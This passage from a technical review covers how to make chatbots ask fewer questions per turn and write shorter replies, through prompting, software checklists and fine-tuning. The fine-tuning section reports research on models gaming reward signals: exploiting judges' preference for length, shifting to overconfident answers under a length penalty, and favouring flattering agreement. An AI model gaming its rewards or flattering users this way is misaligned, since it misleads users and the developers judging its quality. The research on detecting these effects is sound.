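A small extension of these ideas covers stacked questions. Suppose that a chatbot needs K answers and asks k questions per turn, which takes K ÷ k turns. Each turn carries some risk of losing the user. Part of that risk, a, comes with any turn, since the user has to wait for the message and return their attention to it. The rest, b × k², comes from the number of questions in it. Squaring k means that the second question in a message adds more risk than the first, and the third adds more than the second. Over the whole conversation, the risks add up to

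total risk = (K ÷ k) × (a + b·k²) = K × (a/k + b·k)

The first term shrinks as k grows, because there are fewer turns, while the second term grows. The total is lowest where its slope, K × (−a/k² + b), is zero:

k = √(a/b)

The table uses invented values, with K = 8 and b = 0.02. Adding up the risks from each turn overstates the losses because each user can leave only once, so the table also gives the share of users lost, 1 − (1 − risk per turn)^(number of turns).

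| Questions per turn | Turns | Total risk if a = 0.02 | Users lost | Total risk if a = 0.08 | Users lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.80 | 57% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 34% | 0.64 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.68 | 56% | 0.80 | 64% |

When a is 0.02, the formula gives k = 1, so the chatbot should ask one question at a time. When a is 0.08, it gives k = 2. If the square root isn't a whole number, comparing the totals for the whole numbers just above and below it shows which to use. Asking two questions per turn is better than asking one only if a is more than twice b, and asking three is better than asking two only if a is more than six times b.

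For a slow research agent, a is large. The agent may work for several minutes between messages, and by then the user has probably turned to something else. Each extra turn interrupts the user again and risks losing them. But b is fairly small, because the questions stay on the screen and the user can answer them by number. Such an agent may reasonably ask about scope, dates and preferred sources in a single message. *Is That Clear* cites OpenAI's deep research tool, which does this kind of slow work, as an example of an assistant that asks before it answers.

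A little evidence suggests that people welcome questions at the start of a complex task. In *Asking Questions the Right Way*, Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) gave people such tasks with and without a system that first asked them questions and then wrote the request for them. With the system, average reported workload fell from 39.6 to 21.7 on a standard scale, and everyone got a satisfactory result from the model's first reply, compared with one to twelve turns without it. But only four people took part, and the researchers call the results exploratory.

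A voice interview is the opposite case, and asking one question at a time is clearly the better choice. An extra turn adds little burden because the next question comes within seconds and the person is already listening. Stacked questions are much harder to answer, because the listener can't look back at them and has to remember the second while answering the first. For people with suspected dementia, such as the patients in Breithaupt and colleagues' study, b would presumably be even larger.

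These conclusions assume that the burden grows faster than the number of questions. If it grew only in proportion, the risk per turn would be a + b·k and the total would be K × (a/k + b), which falls as k rises, so it would be best to ask all eight questions at once. The studies above don't show which kind of growth is closer to the truth. The clinic patients' remarks suggest that the burden grows faster for unrelated questions than for a natural pair, such as what the symptom is and when it started.

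The formula also keeps the number of questions, K, fixed, which favours stacking. A chatbot that asks one question at a time can drop any that an earlier answer has covered, as GPT-4 did about once per patient in the first clinic study. In the table's second case, dropping two of the eight questions would lower the total risk of asking singly from 0.80 to 0.60, below the 0.64 for asking in pairs. Stacking therefore makes most sense when each question in a message would be needed whatever the answers to the others.

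### When to stop asking

Studies of automated diagnosis give some idea of when further questions stop helping. In *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) created simulated patients from hospital records. Various language models asked each patient either 10 or 20 questions, then listed the most likely diseases. The best system combined a language model with two smaller models, one trained to choose questions and one to suggest diagnoses.

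| Best system's result | After 10 questions | After 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first, Chinese hospital | 50% | 51% |
| Correct disease in the top five, Chinese hospital | 81% | 84% |
| Correct disease ranked first, US intensive care | 31% | 32% |
| Correct disease in the top five, US intensive care | 56% | 58% |

A gain of one percentage point means that one more patient in a hundred gets the right disease at the top of the list, and the hundred patients would have to answer a thousand more questions between them to achieve it. Many of the other models did worse after 20 questions than after 10. Sun and colleagues suggest 10 as a suitable threshold, but they compared only 10 and 20, so accuracy may have levelled off well before the tenth question.

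In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models at more interview lengths, using 1,387 diagnostic cases turned into interviews with simulated patients. When allowed longer interviews, the models asked more relevant questions, but their accuracy typically levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. Only HuatuoGPT gained much from more turns.

When Mohamed and colleagues gave the most accurate model, Kimi-K2.5, the complete written record, it diagnosed 72% of cases correctly. In interviews of up to 20 turns, it obtained only 14% of the recorded information and diagnosed 42% correctly. Accuracy levelled off because most later questions were of little use. Human doctors chose better questions. On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians were right 48% of the time after an average of 7.3 turns, compared with 27% after 12.3 turns for five models.

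Limiting the number of questions can't make up for choosing them badly. Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 wrong diagnoses. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few decisive questions. In 40%, it often had enough information but hedged instead of committing to an answer. More questions could have helped in the first group, if they were the right ones, but would only have wasted the patient's time in the second.

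Simulated patients don't lose patience, so the range of 6 to 12 turns is best read as the length beyond which a chatbot should need a reason to continue. A clinic's intake interview has a different end point, because the doctor needs to know about allergies whatever the diagnosis. Even there, one patient who came in for a simple matter resented having to go through past surgeries. GPT-4 sometimes explained why it was asking, and Li and colleagues think this may have led patients to disclose more.

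The best test of a clarifying question is whether any likely answer would change what the chatbot does next. If a repair chatbot will suggest cleaning the filter first for any make of dishwasher, it doesn't need to ask for the make until the user reports that the filter was clean.

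## Reducing length and questions by prompting

Editing the system prompt is the easiest way to make a chatbot write shorter replies and ask fewer questions at a time. A one-sentence instruction to limit questions usually helps, but models break it often enough to matter. It is probably more reliable to store the list of topics in ordinary software and give the model one topic at a time. Few researchers have tested any of these methods separately, so much of the evidence comes from developers' accounts of what they tried.

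### Setting a limit on questions

The simplest instruction is "Ask at most one question per message." The words "at most" matter because a chatbot told to ask exactly one question per message will ask one even after the user has said goodbye.

Models vary widely in how well they follow such a rule. The prompted chatbots in the psychiatric study and the chatbot that interviewed students often broke it, while GPT-4 at the walk-in clinic seldom did. If each clinic conversation covered most of the script's 15 questions, about 2% of GPT-4's messages with a question had more than one. The studies counted differently, which may explain some of the gap, but the clinic's chatbot also had an easier task because its questions were already written, while the psychiatric chatbots had to make up their own. Operators should probably write their questions in advance if they can.

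Anthropic has used a limit like this for its chatbot, Claude, and publishes the main system prompts. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude "tries to avoid overwhelming the person with more than one question per response". By July 2026, the wording was firmer, and Claude "avoids more than one per response" (Anthropic, *Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the version of 9 November 2026, keeps this wording. (The pages have titles in several languages, but the prompts are in English.)

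The prompt for a more capable model has no such limit among its instructions on tone. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, keeps the rest of the sentence, which tells Claude to try to address an ambiguous request before asking for clarification. There are at least two possible explanations for the difference, both of them guesses. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did what they forbid. By that reasoning, Fable 5.1 may not need the rule because it seldom asks several questions at once. Alternatively, Anthropic may have found that newer models follow numerical limits too rigidly. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, tentatively explains a similar change to the rules on web searches this way.

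A strict limit of one question per reply can conflict with what a user needs. If someone asks for the dose of a child's medicine without giving the child's age or weight, Anthropic has Claude Opus 5 ask for both. Under the limit, Claude would have to treat "How old is your child, and how much do they weigh?" as one question or make an exception.

*Evolution of Claude System Prompts*, a history of the prompts since 2024, lists the one-question limit among the "most reliable patterns" for writing such prompts. But the prompts only show what Anthropic wants from Claude, not how often Claude complies. The published prompts are also incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a rule that Fable 5.1 could recite but that is missing from the published text.

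Operators who build their own chatbots on Claude don't get these instructions automatically. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not its API, the interface other companies' software uses to access the model. OpenAI's October 2025 guidance wouldn't give operators a limit either, as its Valentine's card example shows.

### Saying what counts as one question

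A model can obey a limit on questions by packing several into one sentence. Something similar seems to have happened with lists. An earlier Claude prompt discouraged bullet points without giving a reason, and Breunig thinks this is partly why the model wrote "bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", with short points squeezed into dense paragraphs. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule and added the reason that formatting can seem too formal in a friendly or emotional chat.

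In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo interview simulated children about suspected abuse. Their prompt defined a question more narrowly, telling the model to "only generate a single, one part question" and to ask about only one detail of the child's account at a time.

They arrived at this prompt by trial and error. Their first attempts included detailed interviewing guidelines, and the resulting questions were often too long, complicated and in several parts. The final prompt was much shorter and, by their account, substantially reduced multipart questions. But they didn't include multipart questions among the five things they measured, and the final prompt differed from the earlier ones in content as well as length, so it's unclear how much the explicit definition helped.

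Some multipart questions remained. In one message, GPT-4 asked how a child liked to play on a slide, whether the child had a special way of playing alone, and whether they often played with someone else.

The table compares GPT-4's 16 interviews with those of two groups of people. Recommended questions are mostly open, such as "Tell me what happened." Questions that are not recommended include yes-or-no, repeated, unrelated and overly long ones.

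| Average per interview | GPT-4 | Students without feedback | Professionals after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended questions | 8.7 | 8.1 | 18.8 |
| Other questions | 17.7 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Relevant details obtained, out of 9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Wrong details obtained | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

GPT-4 evidently did badly because it could not keep an interview on course, a problem that has little to do with the number of questions per turn. When a simulated child changed the subject to anime, GPT-4 asked which anime they had been watching, and the interview moved on to the penguins in *Madagascar*. Each of those questions asked for one thing, as the prompt required, but none concerned the suspected abuse. GPT-4 did much better when it only had to write the next question for an excerpt from an interview. In that task, 67.8% of its questions were open invitations to talk, compared with 5.4%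 of the psychologists'.

Operators can define what counts as one question by giving examples that break the rule, such as "'Do you smoke or drink?' counts as two questions." If the model applies this too strictly, it may split natural pairs and add turns for no benefit. Patients at the clinic, for example, had little trouble with the paired question about earlier treatment. The prompt should therefore list any pairs the operator wants to keep together as exceptions.

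### Limiting length and saying where to stop

Operators can describe the length they want in words or give a number. Anthropic mostly describes it. Its 2026 prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 call for replies that are "focused, brief, and concise", with a high-level summary unless the user wants depth. The Fable 5.1 prompt also allows Claude to spread an answer over several turns and to mention that it has more to add. This addition is sensible if models write long replies partly because they try to complete the task in one message.

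A description such as "concise" lets the model write more for a hard question than for an easy one, but the operator can't easily check whether a reply complied. Software can easily check a 40-word limit, but the limit is the same for every request, and a model may treat it as a target. Breunig suspects that Claude did this with web searches. An earlier Claude prompt recommended one search or other tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. Its replacement reads "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." A number seems reasonable for an interviewer, whose messages all do much the same job, but a description is safer for a general assistant.

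Some providers also offer a setting outside the prompt that controls length. OpenAI introduced one called verbosity with GPT-5 in August 2025, and developers can set it to low, medium or high. It doesn't lengthen the prompt, but it is coarse and isn't designed to control the number of questions. A token cap is a poor substitute for these methods because it cuts replies off without making them more concise.

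A stopping rule is an instruction about how a message should end. For an interviewer, the rule might be "Ask the question, then stop." For an assistant, it might be "Stop once you have answered. Do not offer more help." The assistant rule directly addresses closing offers, which a general request for brevity may not prevent. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 for a birthday banner, the prompt already called for brief replies, but after drawing the banner the model still offered to add the child's name or age, or to change the colours.

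Stopping rules can make a chatbot seem abrupt. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic instructed Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it, then removed that instruction in the Fable 5.1 prompt. Breunig wonders whether the old rule ended conversations too suddenly or, less charitably, whether people used Claude less because of it. Anthropic kept a narrower rule that Claude shouldn't try to get another message from someone who is ready to leave. A chatbot that interviews patients can instead leave them unsure whether to continue when a message ends without a question, so its prompt should specify how the last message differs from the others.

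### Giving an example

A short example can convey what would take a paragraph to describe. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared an example with written guidance as ways to improve clarifying questions in *One More Turn, Less Regret*. They gave models ambiguous questions, such as where the City-County Building is, and paired them with a simulated user who had one meaning in mind.

One version of the prompt included an example conversation in which the assistant asked which city the user meant, then answered. Another gave written guidance on when to ask and when to answer. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two methods, because the first version also included a few written rules and the second included short examples.

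They scored each conversation with a reward:

reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model settles on the right meaning and 0 otherwise. The deduction for length depends on how many tokens the model writes. The penalties are for faults such as asking questions that don't help separate the possible meanings, or asking more questions after the meaning is clear.

| Model and prompt | Right meaning | Clarifying turns | Reward |
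|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, no addition | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.566 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, example | 69.3% | 0.95 | 0.571 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, guidance | 71.5% | 1.01 | 0.586 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, no addition | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.565 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, example | 77.0% | 1.07 (doubtful) | 0.568 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, guidance | 77.6% | 1.60 | 0.575 |

Written guidance did slightly better for both models. With Qwen, the example led to fewer clarifying turns but more wrong answers. For Llama, the paper reports a drop from 1.63 turns to 1.07, which would be by far the largest effect in the table, but this is probably a copying error. The turns, cost and penalties printed for Llama with the example match those for Qwen with no addition. They also don't fit the reward formula, since subtracting the printed cost (0.114) and penalties (0.032) from the success rate (0.770) gives 0.624, while the printed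 reward is 0.568. If that reward is right, cost and penalties totalled about 0.202, only slightly less than the 0.210 without the example.

Both additions therefore had small effects, at least with cooperative simulated users. The study also didn't measure questions per turn, so it is better evidence of whether a chatbot asks useful clarifying questions than of whether it asks several at once.

Models may also copy the wrong part of an example. Willison's request for a banner came from an example in Claude's prompt, in which Claude declines to draw a famous blue hedgehog and draws a skateboarding axolotl instead. Fable 5.1 also drew the axolotl and described it in almost the same words, but it added a closing offer that isn't in the example. This was a single reply, and the request was identical to the one in the example, so it is an extreme case of copying. Still, a chatbot whose intake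 prompt includes a sample conversation about headaches might ask about headaches when the patient has a sore knee.

Newer models may need examples less. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, who works at Anthropic, as saying that examples "tend to constrain" its latest models because the models are more imaginative than the examples. That constraint is a drawback in a coding tool such as Claude Code, but an operator may well want it in an intake interview. A few short examples of good and bad questions seem better than a full sample conversation because they give the model less to copy.

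### Repeating the instruction late in the conversation

A rule at the top of the system prompt can be thousands of words away from the latest message by the twentieth turn. In its October 2025 prompts, Anthropic warned that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations" and described reminders that Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message. The 2026 prompts still mention them. The patient chatbot in the psychiatric study received similar reminders.

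An operator can attach a sentence such as "Ask one question, then stop" to each new message. If the software keeps every copy, a 30-turn interview will contain 30 of them. Anthropic's prompting guide *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅* describes a test feature that removes the old copy when the next user message arrives, so only the latest one remains.

The guide instead uses the feature to tell Claude to request everything it needs from other software in one response. This saves time because software can answer ten requests at once. An operator whose chatbot also looks things up should specify that the instruction applies only to tools, in case the model also starts asking the user several questions at once.

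A reminder may also displace other instructions. Sayed, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *A Conversational Agent for Providing Personalized Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP) Support* that their model followed prompts with several instructions poorly and often defaulted to the last one. Similarly, a chatbot reminded to limit its questions may ask only one but stop being kind. The reminder should therefore be short and cover only the rules that the chatbot has been breaking. None of these sources measured how much a reminder helps, but an operator can test this by comparing questions per turn early and late in long conversations, with and without the reminder.

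### Keeping the checklist in code

Listing topics in the prompt can lead the model to cover several at once, and doesn't guarantee that it will cover them all. Wei and colleagues had 48 people talk to GPT-3 chatbots about sleep, food, work and exercise. The prompts listed 18 items across the four subjects, such as when the person went to bed and how they rated their sleep. Some prompts presented the items in a structured format and others in a descriptive one, and some also gave the chatbot a personality.

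The chatbots covered 79% of the items, or about 14 of the 18 for a typical participant. The format of the list and the chatbot's personality could both affect how many items it covered. GPT-3 is long out of date, and current models presumably miss fewer items. But if the list exists only in the prompt, nothing outside the model keeps track of which items are missing.

The alternative is for ordinary software to hold the list and run the interview:

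1. The software picks the first item without an answer and puts only that item in the prompt.
2. The model writes a question about it.
3. When the user replies, a separate request to a model extracts every answer in the reply, including answers to later items.
4. The software records those answers. If one is incomplete, it keeps the item open and notes what is missing.
5. It moves to the next open item, or ends the interview if there are none.

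When the model is shown only one item, it should be much less likely to ask about four. The software also returns to the list when the conversation drifts, which GPT-4 failed to do in the child interviews.

Sayed and colleagues offer some support for dividing the work among separate prompts. They built a chatbot on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer questions about PrEP, medication people take to avoid catching HIV. They first asked the model to write an answer and check its relevance in the same prompt, but the check didn't work until they moved it to its own prompt. They also used one prompt to decide whether the chatbot needed more information from the user and another to ask for it.

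This evidence is fairly weak. The developers and at least one HIV expert reviewed 60 replies over ten rounds, and the team described what it noticed but did not report how often the model followed its instructions. The published Claude prompts contain dozens of instructions, which suggests that newer models can handle more than Gemini 2.0 Flash could. Seven people who compared the PrEP chatbot with plain Gemini rated Gemini higher on eight of ten qualities. Dividing the work may not be the cause, because the two systems differed in many ways, including the PrEP chatbot's use of Reddit posts. But a reply assembled from separate parts can easily read less smoothly.

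Keeping the list in code has other drawbacks. Every turn needs an extra request to a model, which adds expense and delay. If that request misses an answer, the chatbot will ask for something the user has already said, which is probably more annoying than two questions in one message. The interview can also become mechanical, as it did with an early version of the psychiatric chatbot. Giving the model the recent conversation along with the current item helps it acknowledge what the user has just said. The model can still ask three things about one item, so the prompt needs its other rules too.

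### A sample prompt for an intake interview

The prompt below is for a clinic that collects information before an appointment. The clinic's software fills in the parts in braces.

> You interview patients before they see a doctor. You do not diagnose or recommend treatment.
>
> The current item is: {item}. Still missing from the patient's answer: {missing part, or "everything"}. Ask only about this.
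>
> Ask at most one question per message. A question must ask for one fact. "Do you smoke or drink?" counts as two questions. So does "When did it start, and how bad is it?" Patients often answer only part of a message that asks for several things, which leaves a gap in the doctor's record.
>
> Write no more than 40 words. You may first respond to the patient's answer in one short sentence. Then ask the question and stop. Do not repeat the patient's answer, list possible causes or offer other help.
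>
> If the patient asks why you need to know, explain in one sentence and ask again. If the patient does not want to answer, accept that and do not ask again.
>
> If the patient may be in immediate danger, ignore the rules above and send this message: {emergency message}.
>
> If the item is "finished", thank the patient and say that the doctor will read the answers. Do not ask anything.

After each message from the patient, the software adds a reminder: "One question about {item}, at most 40 words, then stop."

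This prompt is an untested starting point. The 40-word limit is a judgement, but it is well above the average of about 16 words a message used by clinicians who interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The prompt includes a reason for the one-question rule because a reason may help the model handle cases that the examples don't cover. A clinician should write the emergency message, and the clinic shouldn't rely on the prompt alone to detect emergencies.

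Suppose the current item is when the problem started, and the patient has just written, "I keep getting headaches behind my eyes." This reply fails:

> I'm sorry you've been having headaches behind your eyes. They can have many causes, including tension, eye strain and sinus problems. To help the doctor, could you tell me when they started, how often they happen and how severe they are? Are you taking anything for them? I can also explain how to keep a headache diary if you'd like.

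It has 64 words and two question marks, but it asks for four facts. It also repeats what the patient said, lists causes and ends with an offer. A reply that follows the prompt needs only eight words:

> That sounds unpleasant. When did the headaches start?

The other three questions, about frequency, severity and medication, are separate items on the software's list. The chatbot will ask about each one in a later turn unless the patient mentions it first.

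The software can catch many such failures before the patient sees them. It counts the words and question marks in each draft, and if either count is over the limit, it returns the draft to the model with a note about what to fix. If the second draft also fails, the software sends the patient a question the clinic wrote in advance for that item. Patients wait slightly longer for every message because the software holds each reply until it is complete, and they wait longer still for a rewritten one.

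Counting question marks won't catch every reply that asks for several facts. Without the question about medication, the failing reply would have one question mark and still ask for three facts. A second model could check for this, but it would also make mistakes, so someone at the clinic should still read a sample of conversations.

The clinic should repeat its tests whenever it changes models, because instructions that helped one model can make the next perform worse. Breunig describes a reviewer, Mike Taylor, whose saved instructions for making presentations gave terrible results with Claude Fable. The results were much better after Taylor deleted a good part of the instructions. The clinic can test its own prompt by removing one rule at a time and checking whether the chatbot asks more questions per turn or writes longer replies.

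## Reducing length and questions by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a chatbot write shorter replies without an instruction in every prompt, and can make it follow length limits far more reliably. It can also unintentionally damage other abilities. In one 2026 experiment, a penalty that shortened replies by a sixth reduced a model's accuracy on trivia questions from 56% to 41%. There is less evidence on whether fine-tuning reduces the number of questions a chatbot asks. Training on sample dialogues roughly halved the length of one chatbot's turns, but the chatbot asked slightly more questions per turn.

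A developer who wants shorter replies can change the preference data, the reward model or the training objective. Simpler corrections, such as balancing the data, have had mixed results, so newer methods are meant to be more precise.

### A length penalty in the training objective

Many developers of open models use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO lengthens replies too. Preferred replies in the HH-RLHF dataset average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet a model trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long.

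Their remedy adds one term to DPO's loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = −ln σ(z)

z = β × [ln(π(y_w | x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | x)) − ln(π(y_l | x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | x))] + α × (|y_w| − |y_l|)

Here y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the rejected one, and |y| is a reply's length in tokens. The model in training is π, and π_ref and β have the same meaning as in RLHF. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The strength of the length penalty is α, and when α = 0 the formula is ordinary DPO.

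When the preferred reply is the longer one, the new term is positive, so the loss is already lower and the pair changes the model less. If α is 0.01 and the two replies differ by 100 tokens, the term is +1 when the preferred reply is longer and −1 when it is shorter. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and z equals the new term. The weight of a pair in training is σ(−z), which is σ(−1), or 0.27, when the preferred reply is longer and σ(1), or 0.73, when it is shorter. Ordinary DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.5.

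The penalty's strength, α, needs to be chosen carefully because the penalty grows with every extra token, while the raters' preference for the longer reply may not. In the earlier example, raters picked the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time, and ideal training at β = 0.1 raised its odds 58-fold. With the penalty, training multiplies those odds by exp((0.405 − α × extra tokens) ÷ β). The table assumes that raters prefer the longer reply 60% of the time, whatever the difference in length.

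| Extra tokens in the longer reply | Change in its odds, no penalty | Change in its odds, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58 times as high | 7.8 times as high |
| 40 | 58 times as high | 1.06 times as high |
| 100 | 58 times as high | about 380 times lower |

The penalty almost exactly cancels the bias at 40 tokens, but at 100 tokens it produces an opposite bias stronger than the one it was meant to correct. No single α suits every pair, so a developer has to try several values and check replies both to requests that need detail and to requests that don't.

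Park and colleagues tested the penalty on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. GPT-4 compared 256 answers per setting with the replies people had preferred. The penalised models wrote much shorter answers. They won slightly more often on HH-RLHF and slightly less often on summaries of Reddit posts, but neither change was statistically significant. This is a good result because GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher.

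Raising β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, also shortens replies, but it seems to work less well than a length penalty. Runs with a low β and a length penalty produced replies about as long as those from runs with β = 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on the summaries. In another comparison, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate never improved after that. With the penalty, length barely rose and the win rate kept climbing for two passes. Park and colleagues suspect that models trained with ordinary DPO quickly learn to exploit the judge's bias and then learn little else.

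The penalty didn't fully remove the bias toward longer replies. In DPO, the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one acts as its score. On replies from the dataset, this score had little or no tendency to rise with length, but on the models' own replies, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score. A developer who tests only on the original data would miss this remaining bias.

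*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another remedy, SamPO, which samples tokens from the preferred and rejected replies so that the two contribute more evenly to the calculation.

### A reward model that ignores length

Developers who train a reward model can try to stop it from using length at all. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as free of length bias if it would give a reply the same score had the reply been longer or shorter but otherwise equivalent. This property, which the paper calls counterfactual invariance, is hard to train for directly because a 100-word answer has no exactly equivalent 50-word version.

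They rely on something that follows from the definition and is easier to check. If length doesn't affect the score, short and long replies should have similar distributions of scores. They sort the replies into bins by length and add a penalty to the reward model's usual loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × sum of MMD over all pairs of bins

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

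If longer replies are better on average, forcing the distributions to match would discard information about quality. Wang and colleagues also tried applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected replies, which discourages the reward model from using length within each group but still lets preferred replies score higher overall, even if they tend to be longer. Matching distributions also can't guarantee that the reward model ignores length. It could overrate long replies to one kind of request and underrate them for another, and the two errors could cancel out within each bin.

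In a test with Llama 3 8B, both versions had higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty, but Wang and colleagues show these results only as plots. They give figures for a different bias, which they introduced by starting 80% of the preferred replies with "Yes, you are right." After training with an ordinary reward model, the chat model started its replies this way on 93% of test prompts. The simpler version of the penalty reduced that to 63%, and the version with separate groups to 20%. A fixed phrase should be much easier to isolate than length, because longer replies are often better.

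### Training on explicit limits

The best length for an answer depends on where it will appear as well as on the request. A user listening to a voice assistant wants a shorter answer than someone reading on a laptop. A general length penalty does not account for this difference, because it treats each request as having one best length. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, therefore trained models to obey whatever length limit the request contains.

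The method reuses existing preference data. Suppose a rater preferred the 105-word dishwasher reply to the 28-word one. The method makes two new training pairs from that choice. The first adds a 115-word limit to the request. Both replies meet it, so the longer one is still preferred. The second adds a random limit between 28 and 105 words, such as 60. The longer reply breaks that limit, so the shorter one is now preferred. If the rater had chosen the shorter reply originally, it would be preferred in both pairs.

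Yuan and colleagues turned 2,977 pairs into 5,954 this way without collecting any new ratings. They report that the original winner loses in 1,083 of them, but their procedure should make it lose in 1,894, the number of pairs with a longer winner. The table shows the results for Llama 2 70B on general requests with a word limit.

| Training | Replies over the limit | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
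| Ordinary DPO | 65.8% | 216 | 4.6% |
| DPO with a length penalty (α = 0.1) | 45.0% | 178 | 7.7% |
| DPO with explicit limits | 7.1% | 151 | 13.6% |

Much of the rise in win rate comes from keeping to the limits rather than from better writing, because any reply over the limit lost automatically. With the limits cut to a tenth, the ordinary model exceeded nearly all of them, while the model trained on limits still exceeded fewer than 10%. GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models, exceeded 49% of the original limits. Current models may need this training less, since even in 2024 Llama 3 8B Instruct exceeded only 7% of the limits before any extra training.

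Training a model to follow length limits doesn't reliably make it concise when a request has no limit. On such requests, one model averaged 158 words, compared with 188 after ordinary DPO, while another averaged 242, compared with 218. The method therefore suits an operator who will put a limit in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues tested only single requests with one fixed wording, so they didn't test whether a model would still follow a 40-word rule in a system prompt at the twentieth turn.

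They also had to reverse the sign of Park and colleagues' length term to make it work. The sign in the formula above follows from the derivation, so the mistake was presumably in an earlier version. Anyone adapting existing code should check the sign, because the wrong one would encourage longer replies.

### What a length penalty can damage

If reward models favour several things besides quality, a penalty on one of them may lead training to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

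adjusted score = score − λ × tokens ÷ 100

They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the strongest penalty.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of that confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
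| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third row shows the chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have concluded the penalty was harmless. The runs without a penalty stayed at the original model's level on confidence and trivia, so the penalty caused the damage, not RLHF in general.

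Lamparth and colleagues argue that the pressure of training shifted from length to confidence. Dropping a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" shortens the reply and can also raise its score, because reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This explains the overconfidence well but the 15-point loss of accuracy less well, because expressed confidence rose by only four points. The shorter replies may also have left a small model less room to work out the answer.

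The penalty's design may matter too. It applies to every token, even in a reply that is already short, whereas the length-adjusted reward in the Qwen3-8B runs depended on a reply's length relative to others in its group. That reward improved the judge's preference score, but this doesn't rule out the same loss of factual accuracy.

In a second experiment, they tested an existing correction that estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across replies to many requests, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among replies to the same request, however, all four of the newer reward models ended up preferring shorter replies, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. When they used the corrected reward models to pick the best of several replies, the results improved in some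 cases and got worse in others, including a drop of 3.6 points in accuracy on school mathematics.

A length penalty might also encourage a model to flatter users by agreeing with them, because agreeing takes fewer words than tactfully explaining why someone is wrong. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty didn't measurably increase agreement.

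They also prove that tests on a fixed set of replies can't settle whether a correction to a reward model has worked. They construct four cases with identical reward models, corrections and test replies, but a different chat model at the start of training. Every score computed from the test replies is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of each reply. Yet training succeeds cleanly in one case and does harm in another. A practical remedy is to use the corrected reward model to train a chat model or select replies, then measure accuracy, length, confidence and flattery in the output. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a bias was gone rather than moved elsewhere. For a chatbot that conducts interviews, questions per turn should also be measured, because a model under pressure to be brief might stop asking necessary questions.

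### Win rates that adjust for length

After shortening a chatbot's replies, a developer will want to check whether quality suffered. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks the new model's reply over a fixed baseline model's. If the judge favors longer replies, the win rate can badly understate the new model's quality.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary replies with replies it gave under different instructions about length. Its win rate against the ordinary replies was 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was told to be concise but include all the necessary information. An operator who successfully removed excess length but relied on win rate might therefore decide that the chatbot had become much worse.

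Their correction fits a formula to the judge's choices:

probability of winning = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction)

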